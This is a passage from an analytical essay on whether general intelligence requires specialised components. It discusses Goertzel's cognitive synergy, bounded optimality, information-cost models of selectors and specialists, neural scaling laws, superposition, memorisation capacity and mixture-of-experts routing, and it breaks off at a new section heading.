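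This argument is about convenience, and it is persuasive for companies that have to maintain such systems, but it has no bearing on how many patterns an agent can learn. The design it supports is also nearly the reverse of cognitive synergy, because good software modules hide their internal workings, while Goertzel's processes need access to each other's unfinished results. A designer who wants both has to choose, at every boundary between parts, whether to make a part easy to replace or easy for other parts to help.

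Only Subhomoy Bakshi, who works at an Indian law firm, explicitly claims that general intelligence needs several components. In *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), he draws on AI research, anthropology, law and economics to list 23 constraints on general intelligence, including that an agent's symbols must connect to things in the world. He argues that facts at one level do not reduce to facts at another, and concludes that no single architectural advance can produce artificial general intelligence.

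The conclusion does not follow, because two descriptions can be irreducible to each other while one change affects both, as printing changed both law and trade. The argument also assumes that many different mechanisms can realise the same higher-level property. If so, an architecture with one kind of part might satisfy a constraint as well as an architecture with ten. Bakshi may be right that general intelligence has many requirements, but that does not show that it needs many components.

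### Objections and replies

Designed architectures have produced few results that anyone can compare with those of large trained models. Goertzel's own projects, from Webmind (1997–2001) to OpenCog and its successor Hyperon, have run in some practical applications. He says their experiments on general intelligence were meant more for understanding the problem than for impressive performance. Sutton's bitter lesson predicts such a record for systems that depend on their designers' ideas about thinking.

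Goertzel replies that neural networks also spent decades producing mostly toy results before the supporting technology caught up. That is a fair reason not to dismiss an approach early, but it could be used to defend almost any unsuccessful idea. His other reply is specific to synergy. Goertzel and Monroe report an earlier argument that ten processes may work together very well even though no five of them do. A half-built system's poor performance might then reveal little about the finished one. This is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because its supporters can blame any failure on a missing part. A useful test would compare a complete design with a single trained network given the same data and compute, then remove the connections between the design's processes and measure how much performance falls.

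Another objection is that fixed boundaries can block useful sharing. A designer who separates vision from language has to decide in advance what may pass between them, and may leave out something that a later task needs. Goertzel's answer is the shared memory, while LeCun's is to let training adjust both sides of most boundaries. Both answers help, but both have drawbacks. In Goertzel's own model, translation uses resources, and a detour through another process is worthwhile only if translation uses few of them. Goertzel and Monroe also say it is especially unclear whether a network of nodes and links suits sensory and motor knowledge, and suggest combining it with neural networks there. In LeCun's design, the more freely training can reshape the modules, the less the designer's original division explains about what the system can do.

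The most serious gap in the argument is the step from limited resources to these particular components. Limited resources do not always favour separate parts, as the repeating blocks showed. The argument also does not determine how many kinds of memory are needed. Goertzel listed six in 2021 and five in his formal model, where he counted sensory and episodic memory as one. He and Monroe name four. These categories come largely from cognitive psychology, which studies humans, so they may not apply to other kinds of mind.

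Goertzel replies that an agent's internal structure should match the structure of its world, and that the human world divides into facts, skills, events and so on. This makes the list plausible for an agent that has to live much as people do. He calls the full reasons complex and refers readers to a book of more than 900 pages. Goertzel and Monroe admit that a comprehensive, detailed model of general intelligence is "not yet at hand".

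Even if the world does divide in this way, engineers may not have to make the divisions themselves. Goertzel describes each of his specialised algorithms as, in a sense, a version of one universal procedure adapted to a particular kind of knowledge. He writes that designers have to adapt the procedure by hand because no existing program can handle specialisation that complex. He expects that a sufficiently advanced AI could do it for itself.

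## The case for one learner that forms its own specialists

The third answer is that the general part of a mind is a process that builds special-purpose processes and divides the work among them, because no single process could do it all with the mind's limited resources. DragonGod takes roughly this position in *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, suggesting that people who practise chess, typing or the piano may develop dedicated neural circuits for those skills, and that this is how people become good at new tasks.

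The essay doesn't explain why limited resources should make a learner divide its work, but two lines of research bear on the question. One studies what the best program for a limited machine would be, and the other studies learners that are penalised for the information they use.

### The best program for a given machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian argued that AI research needed a different definition of rationality. Defining it only as making the best decision ignores the time needed to find that decision, which for a chess program might be 10⁵⁰ times too long. Defining it as making the best use of thinking time doesn't solve the problem, because working out the best use also takes time.

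Russell and Subramanian proposed asking for the best program instead. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs

l* = the program l, among all those that machine M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E),

where V(l, M, E) is the average score that l achieves on M in the environments E. For example, 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 67,108,864 different programs. Some of them play legal chess, and at least one of those has the best expected results against grandmasters under tournament rules. That program is bounded-optimal for that computer, although nobody knows which one it is.

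This definition leaves open whether the best program has parts. Russell and Subramanian proved results for simple agents that run a fixed sequence of procedures and, when time runs out, act on the output of the best procedure that has finished. If the agent knows its deadline, the best program is a single procedure, the highest-quality one that finishes in time. A single procedure is also best if each second of thinking lowers the value of the result by a fixed amount.

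An uncertain deadline can make it worthwhile to run several procedures. Their example is a machine that has to read the address on a letter and choose a bin before the next letter arrives. Suppose a fast procedure takes 1 second and scores 0.4 on average, while a slow one takes 5 seconds and scores 0.8. If the machine always has exactly 5 seconds, it should run only the slow one. If the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the slow procedure finishes in only half the cases, so it averages 0.4. If the machine runs the fast procedure first and then the slow one, it has only the fast result in 50% of cases and the slow result in 40%, so it averages 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52.

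These two procedures do the same job at different speeds, so they are not specialists in different subjects. Bounded optimality gives the third position a standard to aim for, but not a reason to expect specialists. The learning in this model also happens outside the agent. But Russell and Subramanian suggested that an agent with its own learning component may never settle on one best configuration if its program is too small, and will have to keep rewriting itself. A limited learner might therefore have to discard old specialists as well as build new ones.

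### Putting a price on information

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, used mathematics from physics to describe an agent that weighs the value of a decision against the cost of processing information. In the version that matters here, the agent maximises

expected utility − (1/β) × I(W; A).

Utility is a score for how good an action A is in a situation W. The mutual information I(W; A) is the average number of bits that the action reveals about the situation, and it is zero for an agent that does the same thing everywhere. The number β sets how heavily the agent is penalised for using information. The penalty almost disappears when β is very large, so the agent always picks the best action, but it is so heavy when β is near zero that the agent can only follow one fixed habit.

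The solution multiplies the agent's habitual probability for each action, p(a), by e^(βU), where U is the action's utility in the current situation, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Information in this formula is measured in units of about 1.44 bits. Suppose two equally likely situations call for opposite actions, and the right action is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. With β = 2, the agent is right 88 per cent of the time and processes 0.47 bits per decision. It would need a full bit to be right every time.

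A simple search method links bits to effort. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe an agent that draws options at random, favouring those that past experience suggests, and takes the first one that passes a quality test. The number it inspects depends on how strict the test is and how common good options are, not on how many options exist. Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015), in *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making*, add that an agent whose choice departs from its habits by k bits must inspect at least 2ᵏ options on average, which means at least 4 for two bits and at least 16 for four.

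When using information is heavily penalised, even a single unit starts to group situations together. In one of their examples, a shop's program recommends a product to someone who has just bought one of 13 items. The best specific recommendation, such as a sleeve for a laptop, is worth 3. The best-seller in the item's category is worth 2.2, and the best-seller in a wider group 1.6. There are four categories and two wider groups, so if customers buy all the items equally often, these three policies take about 3.7, 2 and 1 bits. If each bit subtracts 0.5 from a policy's value, the policies are worth about 1.15, 1.2 and 1.1, so the program does best of the three by treating all the items in a category alike.

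### A selector with four specialists

A system of several units can avoid some of this loss of detail. Suppose the sorting machine handles letters to sixteen towns, in four regions of four towns each. Each town gets an equal share of the letters and has its own bin. A unit can tell apart only four cases, or 2 bits.

One such unit can use at most four bins, so it sorts 4 of the 16 towns correctly. Suppose instead that one unit, the selector, reads only the region and passes the letter to one of four specialists. Each specialist handles one region and tells its four towns apart, so the system sorts all 16 correctly.

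| Design | Towns sorted correctly | Units stored | Units run per letter | Comparisons per letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One four-way unit | 4 of 16 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| One sixteen-way unit | 16 of 16 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| Selector and four specialists | 16 of 16 | 5 | 2 | 8 |

The two-stage system needs more memory than the sixteen-way unit because it stores 20 cases (4 regions and 16 towns) instead of 16. But it does less computation per letter, and the difference grows quickly with the number of towns. With 1,024 towns and five stages of four-way choices, the system makes 20 comparisons per letter instead of 1,024, although it stores 341 units. An agent with plenty of memory and little time per decision can use this design to recognise more patterns with little extra computation.

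The system in this example stores a separate table for each unit, but a single processor could do all the work by loading the selector's table and then the right specialist's table.

Genewein and colleagues express the same division by giving each stage its own price:

expected utility − (1/β₁) × I(W; X) − (1/β₂) × I(W; A | X).

X is the selector's choice of specialist, and the last term is the information the chosen specialist adds. In the letter example, each stage processes 2 bits, and together they supply the 4 bits needed to pick one of sixteen bins.

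Their own example is a medical system in which an automated first diagnosis decides which specialist sees a patient. There are six types of disease, so always choosing the best treatment takes about 2.6 bits. Units limited to 1.58 bits can do this together, although none could do it alone. This works because the specialist also examines the patient. If the specialist saw only the first unit's report, that report would have to carry all 2.6 bits, which is more than the unit could produce.

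The same example supports the claim that a system can form its own specialists. The six types are two forms of heart disease and two forms of each of two lung diseases. The system has three specialists and a small budget. When all the types are equally common, the best arrangement has one specialist for the heart and one for each lung disease. When heart disease becomes more common, it is best to have one specialist for each form of heart disease and one for both lung diseases. These boundaries follow from how often each disease occurs, how much each treatment helps and what information costs, and nobody wrote them into the system.

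### When dividing the work does not pay

All of this depends on the selector. If the regions on the letters are illegible and the selector has to choose at random, it picks the right specialist a quarter of the time. The system then sorts 4 of 16 letters correctly, the same as a single four-way unit, but has to store five units and run two.

A selector can also be accurate but need too many comparisons. If the letters give only the names of towns, and nothing about a name reveals its region, the selector has to recognise all sixteen names before it can choose. The system then makes 16 comparisons to select and 4 more to sort, which is more than a sixteen-way unit needs on its own. In this example, dividing the work reduces the total only if selecting takes fewer than 12 comparisons.

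Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, show that the best design is sensitive to the selector's capacity. They imagine a call centre that receives 24 kinds of call on three topics, each with two subtopics. It has ten units, none of which can process the 4.6 bits needed to answer every call perfectly. If the first unit can process 1.6 bits, just enough to separate the topics, and the others only 0.1 bits each, a strict hierarchy works well. The first unit picks the topic, a second picks the subtopic, and one of six specialists answers. If the first unit can process only 1 bit and the second 0.5, the strict hierarchy performs worse than a design where two selectors working in parallel jointly choose among eight specialists.

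They also give an exact measure of specialisation, 1 − H/log₂ N, where N is the number of actions open to a unit and H is the entropy of its habits in bits. It is 0 for a unit that uses all its actions equally often and 1 for one that always takes the same action. A call-centre specialist that uses four of the 24 answers equally often scores 1 − 2/4.6, or about 0.56. They compared designs across twelve sets of payoffs and many limits, and the best were hierarchies whose final units were highly specialised.

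That comparison does not show that several units beat one with the same total budget. Each unit had its own limit, so a one-unit design could use only one unit's capacity while other designs could use ten. When one or two of the available units had higher limits than the rest, a one-unit design was among those that did well.

In the model of Genewein and colleagues, a penalty on each bit of information is not enough to make the system divide its work. If one stage has a lower penalty per bit than the other and no limit of its own, the best system gives that stage all the processing. When they let the selector distinguish six diagnoses instead of three, it did all the processing and the specialists added nothing. An agent with limited total resources therefore has no reason to divide its work if one unit can use them all as efficiently as several can. It has a reason if each unit has a cap,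 or if the resources a unit needs rise faster than the number of bits it processes. The number of comparisons rises this way, since one four-bit choice takes 16 and two two-bit choices take 8 in total.

The sixteen towns may not need specialists either. Suppose the bins stand in a grid, the region code on each letter gives the row, and a separate town code gives the column. One unit can then find the row while another finds the column. This takes the same 8 comparisons but only two stored units and 8 stored cases, and it needs no selector. This is the same kind of saving as with the 20-bit frames. Limited resources favour splitting the work in both versions, but they favour a specialist for each group only in the first.

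Information is also an incomplete measure of computation, since a one-bit answer can take an impossibly long search to find if it is encrypted. In their search argument, Ortega and colleagues assume that the agent can check how good an option is in a fixed number of steps. When checking is the hard part, counting bits is little help in deciding how to divide the work.

### Learning who should do what

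In *Specialization in Hierarchical Learning Systems*, Hihn and Braun (2020) turn the theory into a training method. For each input, a selector network chooses one of several expert networks to answer. Training adjusts both the selector and the experts to maximise the quality of the answer minus two penalties. One penalty grows as the selector departs from its usual choice of expert, and the other grows as the expert departs from its usual answers. An expert that happens to do slightly better on some inputs tends to receive more of them, and so can improve further on them.

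In another version, the selector assigns whole tasks. It compares a small dataset from a new task with data from earlier tasks and passes the new task to an expert that has specialised in similar ones. This comes closer to a general process that prepares an agent for new work, but the number of experts is still fixed in advance.

Learning a good division can also take more computation than it saves. The standard method for finding the best arrangement in Genewein and colleagues' model repeatedly evaluates every action in every situation. With sixteen actions and sixteen situations, each round takes 256 evaluations. If an evaluation takes as much computation as a comparison, and the finished system saves 8 comparisons per letter, it must process 32 letters to make up for each round of learning. An agent that meets a kind of problem only once should probably not build a specialist for it.

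### Is this a separate position?

Supporters of a single principle can reasonably claim this view as their own, because the learner has one objective and, in Hihn and Braun's system, one training method improves every part. The view is also compatible with Sutton's lesson and with Silver and colleagues' hypothesis, since neither rules out a system with many parts.

The third position adds the claim that a learner divides its work among specialists because it can process only limited information. Without that limit, the last two terms of the objective disappear, and so does the reason to divide the work. A principle that ignores limits therefore cannot predict specialists. This makes the position a more specific version of the single-principle view, at least as Sutton and Silver hold it.

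Supporters of designed components can raise an objection that is harder to answer, which is that the selector and the learning process are themselves designed. This is true in the existing examples. Hihn and Braun chose a two-stage system and gave each expert its own parameters. Genewein and colleagues limited the first diagnosis to three options. Learning determined only where the boundaries between specialists fell. Mixture-of-experts language models similarly combine designed and learned structure.

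The best reply is that these designs require their designers to know much less about the world. Goertzel's designers have to decide that facts, skills and events need different kinds of memory, while the designer of a selector only has to decide that some inputs will go to different places. Training settles which subjects the specialists cover, so an agent can develop a specialist for a subject its designers never thought of. But this is a difference of degree. A learner that also chose how many specialists to have, and whether to have a selector at all, would support the third position much better.

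### What the position predicts

Since the boundaries between specialists depend on experience, two copies of the same learner should divide their work differently if they are given different mixtures of tasks. If the mixture changes, the boundaries should eventually move, as they did in the medical example. A design with fixed components would keep its main divisions in both cases, and a single undivided process would have none.

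DragonGod cites evidence from infants that fits this prediction. At six months, babies tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces, which they see more often. This counts against a fixed recogniser that treats all faces alike, but it is weak evidence for separate specialists, because a single process with limited capacity might also devote more of that capacity to the most common faces.

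How much the learner specialises should also depend on the capacity of each unit. If the units have ample capacity, or the selector cannot easily identify groups, the learner should form few specialists or none. It should form more if each unit is more limited and the groups are easy to recognise. Supporters of designed components have no reason to expect human-like memories to merge as each process becomes more powerful, and the single-principle view does not imply either outcome.

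Damage should also have distinctive effects. Disabling a specialist should harm one group of tasks, while disabling the selector should harm nearly every task. If the part that builds specialists is separate, disabling it should leave existing skills intact but stop the agent from acquiring new ones in any subject. In Goertzel's design, each kind of memory has its own learning process, so disabling any one of these processes should not stop all new learning.

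A fair test has to measure the limits separately from the organisation they are meant to explain. Otherwise, supporters could explain any organisation by assuming limits that would produce it. An experimenter could train the same learner repeatedly on the same tasks, changing only the capacity of each unit while keeping total capacity constant, and check whether the number of specialists changes as predicted.

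## How many patterns one trained network can hold

An experimenter who wants to vary the capacity of each unit first needs a way to measure that capacity. For a trained neural network, they can either count the bits the network can store or test how its accuracy on familiar material changes when it has to learn something new. The second method is directly relevant to breadth, because a network with a fixed number of parameters may lose some accuracy with every pattern it adds.

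### Learning the most useful skills first

A simple account of this trade-off comes from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They treat what a network knows as a long list of separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. Adding two numbers might be one, and continuing a numbered list another. Their model makes three assumptions:

1. A network has either learned a given skill or not, with nothing in between.
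2. Networks learn the most useful skills first.
3. The share of examples that need the kth skill is proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive number that depends on the data. With α = 1, examples need the second skill a quarter as often as the first, and the third a ninth as often.

A network that has learned the first n skills still does badly on examples that need the others. Its remaining loss, meaning the part that would disappear if it learned every skill, is therefore proportional to

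(n+1)^−(α+1) + (n+2)^−(α+1) + … ≈ n^−α / α.

To halve the remaining loss, the network needs 2^(1/α) times as many skills, which is four times as many if α is 0.5 and 1,024 times as many if α is 0.1. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the network has to grow by the same factor. The training data has to grow faster, because it must include some minimum number of examples of each skill and the later skills are rarer. With α = 0.5, halving the remaining loss takes four times the parameters and eight times the data.

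In this account, learning a new skill does not harm the old ones as long as the network has room. Once it is full, new material pushes out the rarest skills and leaves the common ones intact.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on data they built to satisfy its assumptions. In each of 500 tasks, a network had to determine whether a particular set of three bits, out of 100, contained an odd number of ones. Some tasks came up far more often than others. The networks learned each task suddenly, roughly from most to least frequent, and the average loss over all tasks fell smoothly along the predicted curve.

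Real language models gave less clear results. In the Pythia family, average loss fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.083, although the largest of the seven models did not fit the curve. Taken at face value, that exponent means halving the loss takes about 4,200 times as many skills. To look for individual skills, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the smallest model predicted well, and grouped those that would change the model's parameters in similar ways during training. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. If group sizes reflect how often the model uses each skill, they should fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of −1.083. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

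The prediction is within the margin of error, but the margin is too wide to show how quickly the number of skills needed grows as the loss falls. An exponent of −1.24 would make α 0.24, and halving the loss would then take 18 times as many skills, not 4,200 times as many.

### What later tests found

Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that the riskiest assumption is that skills are all-or-nothing. On most tokens, predictions improved at several model sizes instead of jumping at one. They suggest this is because predicting most tokens depends on many skills, but they accept that learning might be gradual instead.

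*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), which Michaud co-wrote, compares the quantization model with a "Domino" model, in which a network finishes learning one skill before it makes progress on the next. The quantization model predicts that loss falls faster with network size than with training steps, while the Domino model predicts the same exponent for both, which seems closer to published results. Both models fail if the kth skill is needed in proportion to exactly 1/k, because they then predict no improvement from larger networks. This matters because word frequencies in natural language come close to that pattern, though skills need not follow it.

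Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, provide a more favourable test. They trained networks of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on four amounts of text, from 100 to 400 million tokens, and repeated the text as often as was useful. The standard formula for predicting loss, known as the Chinchilla law, adds one term for network size and another for data. It therefore predicts that extra text helps a small network as much as a large one. In fact it helped the large networks more. A formula derived from the quantization model allows for this:

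loss = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α,

where N is the number of parameters, U is the amount of distinct text, and the other letters are constants to fit. Its typical error was 0.0125, against 0.0265 for Chinchilla, although it has one constant fewer. A version with an extra constant, which controls how sharply the limit on size gives way to the limit on data, reduced the error to 0.0080. It did better still when Xu and colleagues fitted the formulas to the three smaller amounts of text and predicted the results for the largest, with an error of 0.006 against 0.015 for the original quantization formula and 0.031 for Chinchilla.

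This is good evidence that size and data jointly limit a network, but weaker evidence for separate skills, because a network that learned gradually could face the same two limits.

Another weakness of the original model is that it treats skills as independent. A network can learn to compute x⁸ much more easily once it can square numbers. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, therefore divide the share of examples that need a skill by the difficulty of learning it, given the skills the network already has. The network should next learn the skill with the highest ratio.

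When Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 64 equally difficult tasks, it tended to learn the more frequent ones earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. They also built pairs of tasks in which the answer to a "parent" task was a step towards the answer to its "child". When the child tasks came up 1.1 times as often as the parents, the network learned the parents first. At five times as often, it learned most of the children first, apparently through direct shortcuts. The mixture of examples can therefore determine whether a network builds on shared skills or learns each task separately. This matters for breadth because sharing skills leaves more room for others. But the tasks are artificial, and the closest to language is writing out numbers in English words.

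### Storing more features than dimensions

The quantization model gives every skill its own share of the parameters, but networks can also store several things in the same place. At each layer, a language model describes a token with a list of a few thousand numbers, and the length of that list is the network's width, or number of dimensions. The network has to represent far more features of the text than it has dimensions, including which of over 50,000 tokens it is processing. It can do this through superposition, which means giving each feature a direction instead of a number of its own and letting the directions overlap.

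Superposition can be illustrated in two dimensions, where three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart, can represent three features. To read a feature, the network measures how far the stored point lies along that feature's arrow and replaces negative results with zero. If only the first feature is present, it reads as 1, while the other two read as −0.5 and become 0, so there is no error. If the first two are present together, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works well for features that rarely occur together, but they interfere with each other when they do.

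*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses a small network to connect this interference to scaling. The network compresses a long list of features into m dimensions and is trained to recover the original list. Changing one training setting made the network store either only about m features cleanly or nearly all of them with overlaps.

When the network stored only the most common features, its loss came almost entirely from the ones it left out, as in the quantization model. The loss then followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. When the network stored every feature, the loss was inversely proportional to its width, m, for a wide range of feature frequencies. This is because when many arrows share m dimensions, the square of the overlap between two of them is typically about 1/m. With 4,096 dimensions, the overlap is about 1/64, so a feature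 adds about 1.6 per cent of its strength to the reading of another. Doubling the width halves the squared overlap and therefore the loss. Among networks of the same width, those with more superposition had a lower loss, so storing many features imperfectly worked better than storing a few perfectly.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They subtracted a constant for the loss that no increase in size would remove, and found that the remaining loss fell as a power of width with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. In the final layer, which turns the network's internal description into a prediction, the squared overlaps between the directions for different tokens also fell roughly as 1/m.

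However, the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that measurements of the final layer do not identify what causes the loss in the rest of the network. The match in overlaps is also weaker evidence than it seems, because random directions have a mean squared overlap of 1/m too. A better test would change the width or the feature frequencies and check whether the measured interference predicts the change in loss. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu now attributes only part of the loss to interference. Another part depends on depth, and he argues that the layers reduce it mainly by averaging. On that view, many layers do similar work and cancel out one another's errors, rather than each contributing a different skill.

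The superposition results suggest that a given gain in accuracy requires a much smaller increase in network size than the Pythia exponent did. At an exponent of 0.91, halving the part of the loss that depends on size takes about 2.1 times the width. Since the number of parameters in such models grows roughly as the width to the power of 2.5, that means about seven times as many parameters. The Chinchilla measurements also give about seven. The Pythia exponent gives 4,200 mostly because it describes the whole loss, including uncertainty in the language itself that no network can remove. The other two results describe only the part that a larger network can reduce, which is the relevant part for estimating how much larger a network must be to recognise a wider range of patterns.

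### Bits per parameter

Training a network on random data measures its storage directly, because the data contain no pattern to learn and the network can only memorise them. A random string of 64 symbols, each from an alphabet of 2,048, contains 704 bits. If a trained network's log loss on that string is 104 bits, the network has stored the other 600. Researchers train a network on more and more random strings until the total it has stored stops rising, then divide that total by the number of parameters.

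*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) uses this method to estimate the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Other methods give lower figures. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li found about 2 bits per parameter using invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for networks that memorised random labels.

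| Material memorised | Bits per parameter | Capacity of a billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 3.6 | 450 megabytes |
| Invented facts | 2 | 250 megabytes |
| Random labels | 0.78 | 98 megabytes |

The third study used much smaller networks than the first. Its fitted line implies that the smallest had about 5,000 parameters, whereas those in the first study had between 500,000 and 1.5 billion. So the figures depend on the network and the task, but in all three studies capacity rose roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

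Facts use up this capacity quickly, because knowing one capital city does not help to work out another. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that a network would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database, after 100 passes through the data. Rules take far less room. Finzi and colleagues' formula gave about 90 billion bits of learnable structure for a trillion tokens of text, which would fit into 25 billion parameters at 3.6 bits each, or 45 billion at 2 bits each. These calculations combine two uncertain estimates and leave out the computation needed to find the structure. They suggest that the largest current networks have room for the general patterns in a very large body of text, and that scattered facts take up much of the rest.

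Filling a network's memory can lead it to learn general patterns. In *How much do language models memorize?*, networks memorised particular examples until they reached capacity. When trained on still more text, they memorised less of it and began to generalise. Once a network can't store every example separately, it can save space by learning a rule that covers many of them.

### Many languages in one network

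Multilingual language models are a good test of these ideas because each language adds words, grammar and facts to learn, and researchers can measure the loss in each language separately. Adding languages to the training text can increase the loss in each of them because the network's capacity is limited. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality.

The quantization model gives an idea of how much a full network's loss should rise when it has more to learn. For example, a full network with α = 0.35, the exponent from the Chinchilla measurements, might have to learn a second language that is just as common in the training text as the first. If the languages have no skills in common, each gets half the room, and its remaining loss is multiplied by 2^0.35, a rise of 27 per cent. If half of each language's skills also serve the other, each language can have two thirds as many skills as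 the first had alone, and its remaining loss rises by only 15 per cent. To avoid any increase, the network would have to be twice as large in the first case and one and a half times as large in the second.

In this example, sharing skills reduces the loss but brings no gain, because the network had already seen enough text in the first language. When text is scarce, a second language can bring a gain. If a network needs 1,000 examples to learn a skill that comes up once in a million words, 200 million words of Faroese would provide only 200. Two billion words of Icelandic, a close relative, would provide 2,000. A network trained on both could learn the skill from Icelandic and use it in Faroese. This is called transfer, and unlike the curse, it does not depend on how full the network is.

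The change in loss after adding a language therefore combines harm from crowding with improvement from transfer. One way to separate the two is to repeat the comparison in larger networks. If extra capacity removes the harm, crowding caused it, and any improvement that remains is due to transfer. Xu and colleagues found that their smaller networks made less use of extra text, which suggests that a small network would also miss some of the improvement from transfer.

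*ATLAS* (2025) makes this kind of comparison on a large scale, measuring how much each of 38 languages helps or hinders each of the others, for a total of 1,406 pairings. It also gives a formula that estimates how much to enlarge the network and its training data as the number of languages grows. *ATLAS* treats the curse as a result of limited capacity, so a developer can add languages without losing accuracy by using a larger network. It also notes how little the field knows about languages other than English. Among the reports from commercial laboratories, only Meta's report on Llama 3 briefly discusses multilingual scaling, and only 8 per cent of that model's training tokens were not English.

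### Sending each token to a few experts

A larger network normally takes more computation for every token. Mixture-of-experts models avoid most of this increase by running only a few of a layer's experts for each token:

1. The router multiplies the list of numbers that describes the current token by its own parameters, and so gives each expert a score.
2. It picks the experts with the highest scores, often between one and eight of them.
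3. It turns their scores into shares that add up to 1. In a common method, two experts with scores of 2 and 1 get shares of 73 and 27 per cent.
4. Each chosen expert processes the token, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to the shares.
5. The result goes to the next layer, whose router makes a new choice from its own experts.

When a chosen expert's output reduces the error during training, the router learns to give that expert a larger share for similar tokens. Developers usually also try to keep the router from sending every token to the same few experts, which would leave the others unused.

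On 6 October 2026, the French company Mistral AI announced Mistral Large 4, one of the largest publicly documented models of this kind. The preview version has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for a given token, according to Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026). Each active parameter takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, so the model needs about 98 billion operations per token instead of the 2.1 trillion it would need if every parameter were active. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* gives 52 billion active parameters for the version Mistral released after further training, which raises the figure to about 104 billion operations.

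The model saves computation but not memory. Lautier reports that even a compressed copy takes up about 610 gigabytes and needs four data-centre processors to run. This is the same trade-off as in the letter-sorting example, and it suits a company with many processors and millions of users much better than someone with a laptop.

### How few experts to use at a time

Recent measurements suggest that networks do best when they use a very small share of their parameters at a time. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) varied the number of experts in a layer from 2 to 256 while keeping the number of active ones the same. The lowest active share, 0.8 per cent, gave the lowest loss at every training budget tested, and the advantage over ordinary networks grew with the budget. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found a similar pattern for five budgets. As the active share fell, the best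 design had more parameters in total, fewer active ones and a lower loss.

*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) puts the best active share at 40 per cent for a model with 30 billion parameters and 22 per cent for one with 671 billion, while Mistral Large 4 uses under 5 per cent. These higher figures do not contradict the other two papers, because the study fixes the total number of parameters and looks for the active share with the lowest loss, so a higher share gets more computation. The other two fix the computation and let the total grow. Their results are relevant to an agent that is short of computation, and this study's to one that is short of memory. Even with the total fixed, the last increases in the active share bring little improvement while the computation rises steadily, so the study recommends a range that extends below its optimum.

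*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why extra experts cost so little. Its upper bound on a network's error depends mainly on the number of active parameters and the amount of training data. The total number of experts, M, affects only one term, which is proportional to

k × log(eM/k),

where k is the number of active experts per token and e is about 2.718. With four active experts, going from 128 experts to 256 raises this term by about 15 per cent, and more training data reduces it. In this form, however, the bound does not explain why extra experts help. If only the active parameters determined how well a network could fit the data, adding inactive ones would bring no benefit, whereas in the experiments it clearly did.

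The storage measurements suggest why loss falls as the total number of parameters grows. Capacity rises with the number of parameters, and a fact takes up space whether or not the network uses it for the current token. A network with a trillion parameters can keep many rare facts in experts that it doesn't use for most tokens. Nobody has shown that the figures for bits per parameter, which come from much smaller networks, carry over to a model like Mistral Large 4.

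### Are the experts components?

The way routing works gives several reasons to doubt that an "expert" is like one of Goertzel's or LeCun's components, each of which has its own job in the mind. The name suggests this kind of division, and Mistral says that the design of a smaller model, Mistral Small 4, enables "efficient scaling and specialization".

The network chooses experts separately for each token at each layer, so no expert receives a whole problem. Mistral Small 4 has 128 experts and uses four for each token. That allows about 10.7 million combinations, and the next token may well get a different four. A 20-token sentence in a network with 40 such layers would involve 800 choices. LeCun's world model, by contrast, makes predictions for the whole system.

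Experts in the same layer also normally share one internal design and one objective. Unlike Goertzel's processes, an expert can't detect that it is stuck or call on another expert. The layer adds the experts' outputs together.

The scaling laws also describe experts only by number and size. They predict a model's loss without any information about what its experts do, which fits better with experts being extra storage than with their being a set of different mental functions. This evidence is indirect, though, because a formula could also predict a factory's output from its number of workers, even if each worker had a different trade.

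Experts can still be components in the broader sense that each has its own function. Any router that does better than chance must send some kinds of token to some experts more than to others. An expert that mostly handles punctuation would be highly specialised by Gottwald and Braun's measure, although nobody would call it a mental faculty.

Two experiments could show how much the division matters. The first would replace the trained router with a fixed, arbitrary rule for assigning tokens to experts and train the network from scratch. If the loss hardly changed, the experts would mainly add storage capacity. The second would disable experts one at a time, as researchers do when they look for task-specific neurons, and check whether disabling each one affects a recognisable ability or scattered, unrelated tokens.

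Multilingual models would be a good place to try both. Mistral describes Large 4 as fluent in more than 160 languages. If its routers sent each language to separate experts, the languages would interfere with one another less, but they would also lose the transfer that comes from sharing parameters. A router that reduces the overall loss should send languages to separate experts where they conflict and to the same experts where they overlap, so the experts need not divide by language.

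## Whether specialised parts arise without being designed

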